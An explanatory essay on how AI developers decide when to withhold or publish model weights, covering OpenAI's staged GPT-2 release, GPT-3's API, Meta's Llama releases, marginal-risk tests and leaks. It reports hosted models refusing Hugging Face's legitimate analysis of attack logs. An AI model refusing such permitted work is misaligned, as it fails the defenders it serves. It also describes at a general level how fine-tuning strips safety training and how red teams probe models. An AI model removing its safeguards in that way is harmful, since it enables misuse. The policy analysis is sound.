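# How AI developers have decided when to stop releasing model weights

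## What counts as releasing weights, and as a criterion for withholding them?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code that runs them. Developers set the weights through training, in which an algorithm processes enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. Some developers then publish the file for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. A few have switched between the two approaches. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, published no more language-model weights until August 2025, and still withholds the weights of its strongest models.

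Whether to release weights matters more than it used to, because models anyone can download are now close behind private ones. On cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, the leading downloadable models performed about as well as private models from four to seven months earlier.

### What a downloader can do

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's weights from its architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure), its training code and the inference code that runs the finished model. Inference code is easy to write, but producing the weights for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who downloads them avoids that expense. This is why arguments about openness focus on the weights much more than on the code.

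A model with downloadable weights is an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and code. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if a licence restricts their use.

The alternative is hosted access, where the user types into a website or sends requests from a program through an interface called an API, and the developer's servers return an answer. The developer can log those requests, limit their number and close the account. Kapoor and colleagues identify five differences when the weights are public: more people can get the model, they can alter it far more freely, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer cannot see what they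 do with it.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, was investigating a break-in on its own systems and wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the commercial hosted models refused, apparently because the real attack commands looked like an attempt to attack someone. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own hardware, so the sensitive material never left the company. An intruder with the same weights would have the same privacy and would also face no refusals from a provider.

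Some people who can download a model cannot run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3, whereas the smaller of OpenAI's two 2025 open-weight models runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which is whether the developer has published the file, from access, which is whether a given person has the hardware, skill and documentation to use it. It estimates that the processors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, cost $200,000 or more. Publishing weights of that size therefore gives a government agency more access than it gives a hobbyist.

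### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but that determined ones will find the file elsewhere or already have it. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while people who hold the weights can choose whether to install a corrected version. As Seger and colleagues point out, those who want to exploit the flaw have every reason not to install it.

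A developer that withholds weights for too long can still release them later, but one that publishes too early cannot take them back. Even so, Commey gives a good reason to doubt that withholding is always the safe default. Withholding delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable model. If well-funded attackers can steal, copy or buy a substitute sooner than small hospitals and volunteer programmers can, withholding delays these defenders longer than the attackers. Commey's result is mathematical, and nobody has yet measured how quickly each group can get a substitute. The result also doesn't show that release is better, since publication would give the model to the many low-skilled attackers who would never have found a substitute.

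### Fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes so that it writes them in the right format. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training, because the model already has its general abilities.

Developers use further training of this sort to make models refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who can change the weights can train it away. Hosted services also use software to screen requests and answers, but that software runs on the developer's servers and is not released with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training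 is the only safeguard still operating after release. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are counted, then depends on whether that training survives. It often does not, and even well-meant fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken it.

Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove a model's safeguards, but one competent team can do it and post the altered copy for everyone else. Some developers sell fine-tuning of their hosted models as a service, and customers have used it to weaken safeguards too. In that case, though, the provider can inspect the training examples and cut the customer off.

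A more robust approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. Filtering the data does not help when a user supplies the missing information.

A model's good behaviour at launch is therefore weak evidence that its weights are safe to release. The developer needs to know how harmful a capable stranger could make the model, and can test this directly with worst-case fine-tuning, which means retraining the model to be as harmful as possible and measuring the result. Thinking Machines, an American developer, ran a version of this test on its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, reports that variants trained to comply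 with harmful requests did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than open-weight models already available.

### The range between closed and open

The standard map of the options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who studied five years of releases and arranged them in six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen at its announcement;
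- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
- hosted access through a website or app;
- access through an API, as with GPT-3;
- downloadable, where the weights are public but other components are not;
- fully open, with weights, data, code and documentation all public, as with the BLOOM model from the BigScience research community.

Staged release fits a little awkwardly on this list because it describes movement between levels. A model released in stages ends up at some other level, as GPT-2 did when it became downloadable. Bengio and colleagues use a later version of the scale with seven levels, which leaves out staged release and gives fine-tuning through an API its own level. Thinking Machines, which sells API fine-tuning, recommends it as a step between ordinary hosted access and open weights because the provider can still revoke access.

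Solaiman treats the choice of users as separate from the level of access. At any level short of fully open, a developer can give access to the public or only to people it has approved, such as vetted researchers. Vetting works tolerably for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw permission. Solaiman calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, because an approved researcher can pass the file on, though it is still some obstacle. Leaks have also made weights public earlier than planned in staged releases, as when those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

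Licences also set legal limits on how people may use released weights. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model, allows almost any use. A restrictive one may forbid commercial use, or use by large competitors. Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family freer licences than the larger ones. These terms matter a great deal to a company with lawyers and assets but very little to a criminal, and Seger and colleagues add that breaches are hard to detect once the weights are public. A model under a restrictive licence is therefore open as far as misuse is concerned, though only partly open for commercial use.

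*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the sharpest break on the scale at the point where the weights become public, because the developer can then no longer update filters, watch for abuse or shut the system down. A "release" may have several dates. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its servers when it announced the model on July 16, 2026, and made the weights available for download eleven days later. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing it.

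### Kinds of criterion

Developers can draw the line between publishing and withholding on quite different grounds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Criterion | What settles the matter | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability threshold | What the model can do, whatever else exists | A developer withholds any model that can break into a defended company network unaided |
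| Marginal risk | What the model adds to existing models and tools | A developer publishes unless its model beats every downloadable rival on hacking tests |
| Lag behind the newest model | The model's place in the developer's own range | A developer publishes each model once two successors are on sale |
| Size | The number of weights | A developer publishes models of up to 30 billion weights and hosts the rest |
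| Commercial value | Expected income or advantage | A developer keeps its coding model private because subscriptions to it pay the wages |
| Legal exposure | Likely lawsuits, fines or licensing duties | A developer holds back a music model while record companies sue over its training data |
| Completion of a test | Whether an evaluation has finished | A developer publishes once outside testers have delivered their report |

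An absolute capability threshold is the simplest criterion to state. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this idea when he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Tse and colleagues build it into a "red zone", in which a developer suspends release. Commey objects that capability alone is not enough, because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if one has many substitutes when it is released and the other does not.

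Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which an open model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already make possible. A model that explains only what any library book explains may be dangerous in absolute terms but add almost no marginal risk. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and a model could pass against one baseline and fail against another. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models, which is a narrower comparison than the one in Kapoor and colleagues' definition. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure marginal risk well enough to base a decision on it.

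A policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026 combines the two approaches, according to Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company first ranks a new model against the strongest open-weight models and the strongest models of any kind. If the new model matches or exceeds the strongest models of any kind, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if the residual risk stays well short of a fixed red line.

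Size and lag are easier to check than either kind of risk, but they are only loosely related to danger. They are also consistent with more than one motive. Solaiman observed that language models with fewer than six billion weights had tended to be more open, while larger ones, especially from big companies, had tended to be more closed. Either caution or a wish to sell the best product would produce that pattern. Commercial reasons can also favour release, since a free model may undercut a competitor or become the standard on which others build. Without further evidence, a decision to withhold or release weights therefore does not show whether the developer acted out of prudence, generosity or commercial interest.

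Requiring a developer to complete safety evaluations before releasing weights is a weaker condition than requiring the model to pass them. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. The model's full weights came out only after safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. A developer that promises only to complete evaluations could release the weights after an alarming result without breaking its promise.

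### When the reason appeared

People can find a respectable reason for almost any decision after they make it, so it matters when they gave the reason. Researchers in medicine and economics address this problem with pre-analysis plans, which commit them to a method before they see the data. Zhang proposes that AI developers commit to their assumptions about attackers in the same way. The idea also applies to release conditions, which published safety frameworks usually state in the form "if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer takes a certain step."

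Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkfield, publishes a model's weights in September. Its reason may fall into any of four classes.

1. **Specific and published in advance.** In March, Larkfield wrote that it would not publish any model that, after worst-case fine-tuning, solved more than 40 of 100 named hacking tasks.
2. **Published in advance but vague.** In March, Larkfield wrote: "We will be careful with powerful models."
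3. **Published with the decision.** Larkfield said nothing beforehand, and its September announcement explains that the model solved too few tasks to worry about.
4. **Published later.** The explanation first appears in November, after critics have complained.

If the model solves 46 tasks, publishing its weights would break the first policy, and anyone with the policy and the score could tell. Under the second policy, Larkfield could say it had thought carefully whether it published or withheld the weights, because no score rules out either choice. Thinking Machines' principle of choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" is closer to the second kind of policy until the company says what evidence would count. It has promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions.

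The first class has its own loopholes. If Larkfield keeps the score secret, it can break its condition without anyone noticing. If it tests the model in July, sees the 46 and raises the limit to 50 in August, it has set the new condition before the release but after the result, and the condition deserves about as much credit as a reason announced on the day. A condition of this form also doesn't require Larkfield to release a model that scores under the limit. Had the model solved just 12 tasks, Larkfield could have kept the weights private for the sake of revenue without breaking any promise.

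The dates show only whether a developer stated its criterion early enough for it to have stopped the decision. They don't show whether a reason given later was the true one, or whether a threshold set in advance was sensible.

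## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages and then stop publishing weights?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but at first withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights (also called parameters) and was trained on 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could write a page of mostly coherent English, with occasional errors such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI published only a version with 124 million weights, about 8% of the full size.

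This broke with custom. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes how AI researchers expected one another to upload the models behind their papers so that others could check the results.

OpenAI named four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. Its evidence was writing samples and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating. It reported no test of whether a spammer or propagandist would do better with GPT-2 than without it. Clark (2024), a former OpenAI policy director, conceded in *Import AI 375* that the company had not run enough experiments to justify each forecast.

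OpenAI had published a reason in advance, but a vague one. Its 2018 Charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in the future. The February post set no condition for releasing the larger versions. OpenAI called the decision to withhold them an experiment, admitted it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

### From refusal to staged release

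In May 2019 OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights and began to describe its approach as "staged release". It would publish larger versions over time and study the effects after each one, while sharing the biggest versions privately with selected partners. It judged the new version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and noted that many others could already train something similar. (OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million weights. Its later ones gave 124, 355 and 774 million.)

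The May update also listed, for the first time, the factors OpenAI had considered. These included how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, and when others might publish a copy. OpenAI had also looked at signs of actual use, demonstrations of misuse, demand for helpful uses, and expert advice. It attached no number to any of these. It hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish the larger versions.

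OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, although two of the three findings it published with the model were reasons against release. In one group of readers, 72% had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. Detection software had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. The third finding was that OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size copy. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless it changed its mind because of a partner's research or malicious use of the August version. This was the closest OpenAI came to stating a condition in advance, but it did not say how much misuse, or what sort of finding, would be enough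 to stop the release.

OpenAI published all 1.5 billion weights on November 5. It said the release would help people build detectors for machine-written text and would give other developers an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the August version. It released the full model even though one partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, which looks like the sort of finding OpenAI meant in its August post.

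In November the company also said it was continuing with its "original staged release plan". The February post contains no such plan. OpenAI may have had one privately, but MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of its stance. Most of the considerations that OpenAI eventually used entered its public account after the first refusal:

| Consideration | First published | How OpenAI used it |
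|---|---|---|
| Fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | February | Against release |
| Other groups' ability to copy GPT-2 | February | At first, a limit on what withholding could achieve; from May, a reason to release |
| Demand for helpful uses | May | For release |
| How easily each size produces coherent text | May | For releasing smaller versions before larger ones |
| Whether software can detect the text | May | For caution in August; for release in November, so that others could study detection |
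| How credible readers find the text | August | For caution in August; for release in November |
| Setting an example of a full staged release | November | For release |

Evidence about credibility first supported withholding the full GPT-2 model and later supported releasing it, because OpenAI changed the comparison. In August, OpenAI compared the credibility of GPT-2's articles with that of a newspaper's and found them uncomfortably close. In November, it compared the full model with the version it had published three months earlier and found little difference.

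### What the tests found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the details. OpenAI first published it in August and updated it for the final release. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the credibility survey. The August figures came from articles that a person had picked as the best of a batch, so Kreps and McCain dropped that step for the later survey. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, using the first sentence of a *New York Times* report on a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 10.

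The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The smallest version scored significantly worse than the other two, but the gap between those two could have been due to chance. Kreps and McCain expected that gap to become statistically significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did somewhat better, with 19 of 200 readers giving it perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million version. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

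This is reasonable evidence that the last increase in size added little, at least for one kind of news story. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 was safe, because the baseline was a model OpenAI had just released. A developer that compared each model only with its previous release could eventually publish a very dangerous one, as long as each step was small enough.

OpenAI ran its own tests of how well software could detect GPT-2's writing. Its first detector looked only at which words and pairs of words a text contained. It classified 88% of texts correctly when the smallest model had written the fakes but only 74% when the full model had, compared with 50% for guessing. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes its writing more predictable, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning another language model, reached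 about 95% on the full model's text. In some trials, though, accuracy fell almost to chance when the fakes were generated with a different method of choosing words from the one used in the detector's training data.

Even a detector with 95% accuracy will be wrong about most of the posts it flags if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, of which machines wrote 100, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will correctly flag 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and account data, such as how fast a user posts.

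Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested GPT-2's potential for misuse by fine-tuning it on four collections of extremist writing, an early, small version of the worst-case fine-tuning test. Each resulting model quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of its source. A leading detector missed most of the output, although it almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated.

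To look for real-world misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, mostly after the February publicity, but no working code and only a few explicit plans. Interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method could not detect the activities of well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers, which they thought were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. They do not say how many forums or posts OpenAI examined. Because the full model was still private, OpenAI could observe only how people had used the smaller ones.

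### Outside copies

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and perhaps $100,000 to reproduce the model. Howard thought the delay was useful because it gave people time to prepare, but worried that it would not stop the most likely serious attacker, a well-funded foreign government. Withholding the model could also leave ordinary researchers without the tool they needed to build defences.

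Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made the first well-known attempt to replicate GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of personal spending and a large amount of free computing from Google. Leahy promised to publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, Leahy kept the weights private, explaining in an *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save someone much of the work of building a better one.

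Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, reached the opposite conclusion. In August, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-weight version, they and their colleagues released their own model with 1.5 billion weights, described in *OpenGPT-2*. They estimated that the computing, which Google again supplied, was worth about $50,000, and said they had no previous experience with language models. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text. They also published the text they had trained on. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that this dataset was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

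The full model therefore stayed out of public reach for about six months, although OpenAI withheld it for nearly nine. The copies clearly affected OpenAI's reasoning. It had cited replication as a factor in May, and by November Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy could not work because motivated people could rebuild the model.

Clark suspects that the refusal provoked people to prove OpenAI wrong, and that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies. Nobody can check this, and there is some evidence against it, since Leahy, the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face all held back large models that year. Clark's point about cost is harder to dispute. Clark roughly estimates that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $500 by 2024, down from perhaps $100,000 five years earlier.

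### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating an ordinary advance to get attention. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published the year before. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reported that the company had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that reporters had seen results from the large model but no researcher Gardner knew of had. Headlines then described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

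OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it had been unable to satisfy itself that the model was safe, and that it was worried about text generators in general. The February post supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it was unsure of the decision. But the announcement that introduced GPT-2 also carried the general warning, and The Next Web blamed this for much of the confusion.

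The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, which it openly said was to start a debate about publishing, but it doesn't show that the safety concern was insincere. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the refusal, arguing that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish. The critics had a stronger case about evidence, because OpenAI made its announcement before doing most of its research into misuse.

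### GPT-3 and the move to an API

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never published them. In June 2020 it began to offer the model through an API, its first commercial product, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing this over publication:

- The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so expensive to run that few organisations besides large companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford an API.
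- OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted the misuse argument at the launch, so OpenAI did not add it when it updated the page that September. OpenAI gave the commercial reason even earlier. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, between the second and third GPT-2 releases, OpenAI wrote that it intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in TechTalks). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level system OpenAI hopes to build. OpenAI was therefore more specific in advance about selling its models than about when it would withhold them for safety.

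The argument from cost is the weakest of the three. It explains why an API would be useful to small customers, but OpenAI could have sold an API and also published the weights. The argument also doesn't apply to the smaller GPT-3 models, the smallest of which had 125 million weights, about the same as the first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while other customers kept their access through the API (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive. The licence would be worth much less if anyone could download the model, so the deal gave OpenAI another commercial reason to keep the weights private, whatever its original motive.

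Experience with the API supported the misuse argument. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, which OpenAI had focused on much less in its forecasts than political disinformation.

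OpenAI published nothing showing that it applied the GPT-2 criteria to GPT-3's weights. It did continue some of the same research. The GPT-3 paper reported that people could tell the largest model's news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, and researchers at Middlebury studied the new model too. But OpenAI did not use these results to decide whether to publish any size of GPT-3, and it announced no stages leading to open weights. Given what was already public, the smallest GPT-3 models would probably have passed the November 2019 comparison easily. Replication did not change the outcome either, as OpenAI still kept GPT-3 private after the fully open BLOOM appeared in 2022 with 176 billion weights.

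OpenAI's move from publishing weights to hosted access can be fairly defended. OpenAI had described its handling of GPT-2 as an experiment, and by 2020 it could offer hosted access, which it had not offered in 2019 and which let many people use a model while OpenAI kept the power to stop them. If hosted access gives most of the benefit with less risk, a developer may not need to ask whether open weights would be safe enough. But hosted access always leaves the developer with more control, so by this reasoning no test result could ever favour publishing weights. OpenAI's 2020 explanation gave outsiders little basis for predicting its return to open weights in 2025.

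### GPT-4 and OpenAI's later account

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the weights and most technical details. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements had not mentioned competition. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though safety would matter more later. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, Sutskever said "we were wrong" and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He based this argument on the great power of future systems rather than on any measured danger in GPT-4.

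A year later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on open weights. OpenAI (2024) replied with a short history of its decisions. It said it had tried a staged release with GPT-2 and had felt confident enough to publish the full model when it "did not observe significant misuse effects". This account is accurate, but it leaves out the copies that others had made and the comparison with the August version. It also describes the 2019 choice in language from the May update, as though staged release had been the policy from the start. On GPT-3, OpenAI repeated its arguments about revenue and misuse but dropped the one about running costs.

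In the comment, OpenAI also offered new evidence for keeping control of its models. OpenAI and Microsoft had recently disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models themselves. It added that it had published weights for other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and it endorsed both open and hosted release.

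Yet OpenAI also told the NTIA that the loss of safeguards in open models had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It was referring to ratings under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing catastrophic risks, and it cited a study that found no significant marginal risk from GPT-4 in the creation of biological threats. Those ratings can't explain why GPT-4's weights were private in 2024, but the wish to stop ordinary misuse could, and so could the income from selling access.

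## On what grounds did Meta publish the Llama weights?

Unlike OpenAI, Meta became more open with its model weights over time. In 2022 it gave its largest language model only to researchers who applied for it. By July 2024 anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta ranked alongside GPT-4. During these years Meta explained at length why openness was good, but said much less about what would make it stop releasing weights.

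| Model | Date | Who could download the weights | Safety tests Meta reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | May 2022 | Anyone, up to 66 billion weights; approved researchers only, for the version with 175 billion | Bias, toxic language, safety in conversation |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers | Bias, toxic language, truthfulness |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the licence, except for the 34-billion versions | The same kinds, plus deliberate attacks by over 350 people |
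| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Anyone who accepted the licence and gave contact details | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, child safety, privacy |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Anyone who accepted the licence, for Scout and Maverick; nobody, for Behemoth | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, child safety |

### Access for researchers

OPT was Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued in *OPT* that researchers could not properly study bias and toxicity in models whose weights they did not have. Sharing the weights would also save others the energy needed to train a similar model. The licence prohibited commercial use so that researchers could measure the model's limitations before businesses relied on it.

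The largest OPT model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and it scored worse on a test of stereotyping (69.5 against 67.2, where lower is better). Zhang and colleagues left these faults uncorrected because they wanted a faithful copy of GPT-3, and they judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Since they were sharing the model so that people could study its faults, the bad results were a reason to share it with researchers. They did not cite any test result as the reason for drawing the line between 66 billion and 175 billion weights.

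In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained modest-sized models on far more text than usual. Their version with 13 billion weights beat the larger GPT-3 on most tests and ran on a single graphics processor. They released the models "to the research community", hoping to widen access to the study of language models. Only researchers could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta published the code under a free software licence, but *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, notes that the licence for the models allowed only research.

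Touvron and colleagues ran standard safety tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Larger models tended to be more toxic, and the largest answered only 57% of trick questions truthfully. They warned that such tests were not enough to understand the risks. They reported no tests of whether the models could help with hacking, fraud or weapons.

### What the leak showed

About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the LLaMA weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread quickly.

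The leak confirmed Solaiman's warning about vetted downloads, since a single recipient can pass the file on. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and about 63% with 1,000. A developer can therefore have some confidence that weights will stay within a handful of trusted partners, but not within a whole research community.

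The leak did not test hosted access. The model was also unusually tempting to share, because its smaller versions could run on equipment that many hobbyists owned. Fewer people have a reason to share a model that needs a room full of processors.

The leak also didn't settle whether publishing LLaMA was harmful. US legislators reacted with alarm, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). But useful projects also appeared quickly. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, records that by April 2023 volunteers had built OpenAssistant, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. Researchers with approved copies could do this sort of work too, so it is hard to say how much of it depended on the leak. Useful projects are also easier to observe than fraud, because the people behind them tend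 to announce them.

Meta did not cite the leak when it explained why it was releasing Llama 2 to everyone. The Llama 2 paper, published five months after LLaMA, listed the first LLaMA among existing "public releases", although Meta had restricted access to it.

### Llama 2 and the missing 34B models

Llama 2 was the first Llama model that businesses could use commercially. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama 2* that releasing the model would let outsiders help find and fix faults, and would let small firms build on a model they could never afford to train. They believed that open release "when done safely" would benefit society, but did not say what would make a release unsafe.

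Meta published the model in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each size came as a base model, which continues a piece of text, and as a chat model, which Meta had trained further to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Meta had also trained base and chat models with 34 billion weights but held both back, citing in a footnote "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red-teaming means having people attack a model to find out how it fails.

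More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tested Llama 2 over several months by trying to make it break Meta's rules. Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour succeeded. For the smallest model, that figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 as Meta retrained it. But Meta didn't say how low the figure had to be before it would release a model, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the 34B models were from release.

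The 34B models had not obviously failed Meta's safety tests. Touvron and colleagues reported scores for the 34B chat model along with the others. Human raters found that it broke the safety rules about as often as Falcon, another open-weight model, at rates of 3.88% and 4.45%. In automated tests, only 0.02% of its responses were toxic, and it was the most truthful of the four Llama 2 chat models. Meta therefore seems to have held the 34B models back because a test was incomplete, rather than because of a bad result. This is the clearest case in the Llama series of Meta withholding weights for a stated safety reason, although Meta first gave that reason when it announced the decision.

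The footnote described a delay, but Meta never published the general-purpose 34B models. In August 2023, a month after withholding the 34B base model for lack of testing, Meta published Code Llama, a set of programming models built by training Llama 2 further. One of them had 34 billion weights, so anyone could download a model closely related to the one Meta had withheld.

A larger problem with Meta's testing of Llama 2 is that the red team's work went into making the chat models safer, yet Meta published the base models on the same day, with advice to add safety training before using them. On one test, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and its chat version 0.01%. Nearly all of that improvement came from training that a downloader could skip or undo. The red team also tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking. Touvron and colleagues called the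 findings marginal and said Meta had mitigated them. If Meta did that with more safety training, a downloader could skip or undo that training too.

### The tests behind Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's tests for Llama 3.1 405B came much closer to measuring marginal risk. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two studies of "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model.

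In the first study, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced hackers and half novices, attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and the model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

The second study concerned chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from getting the materials to delivering the weapon. Some teams had only the internet. Others also had a Llama 3 model connected to web search, software for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. The scores showed no significant benefit from the model, and Meta concluded that the release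 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions a calculation showing that the sample was large enough, but gives neither the number of teams nor the size of the difference between them, so readers can't judge how large an effect the study might have missed.

Meta also tested whether the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models could break into a computer with known flaws without human help. The models found open entry points but did not get in on any of 43 attempts.

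Meta set a demanding baseline by comparing its model with ordinary internet use, so the model could not pass merely because rival open-weight models were equally dangerous. Its choice of which version to test was a weakness. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted the government to license the most advanced models, objected that Meta appeared to have tested only the version with safety training, and called the work "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Other researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200.

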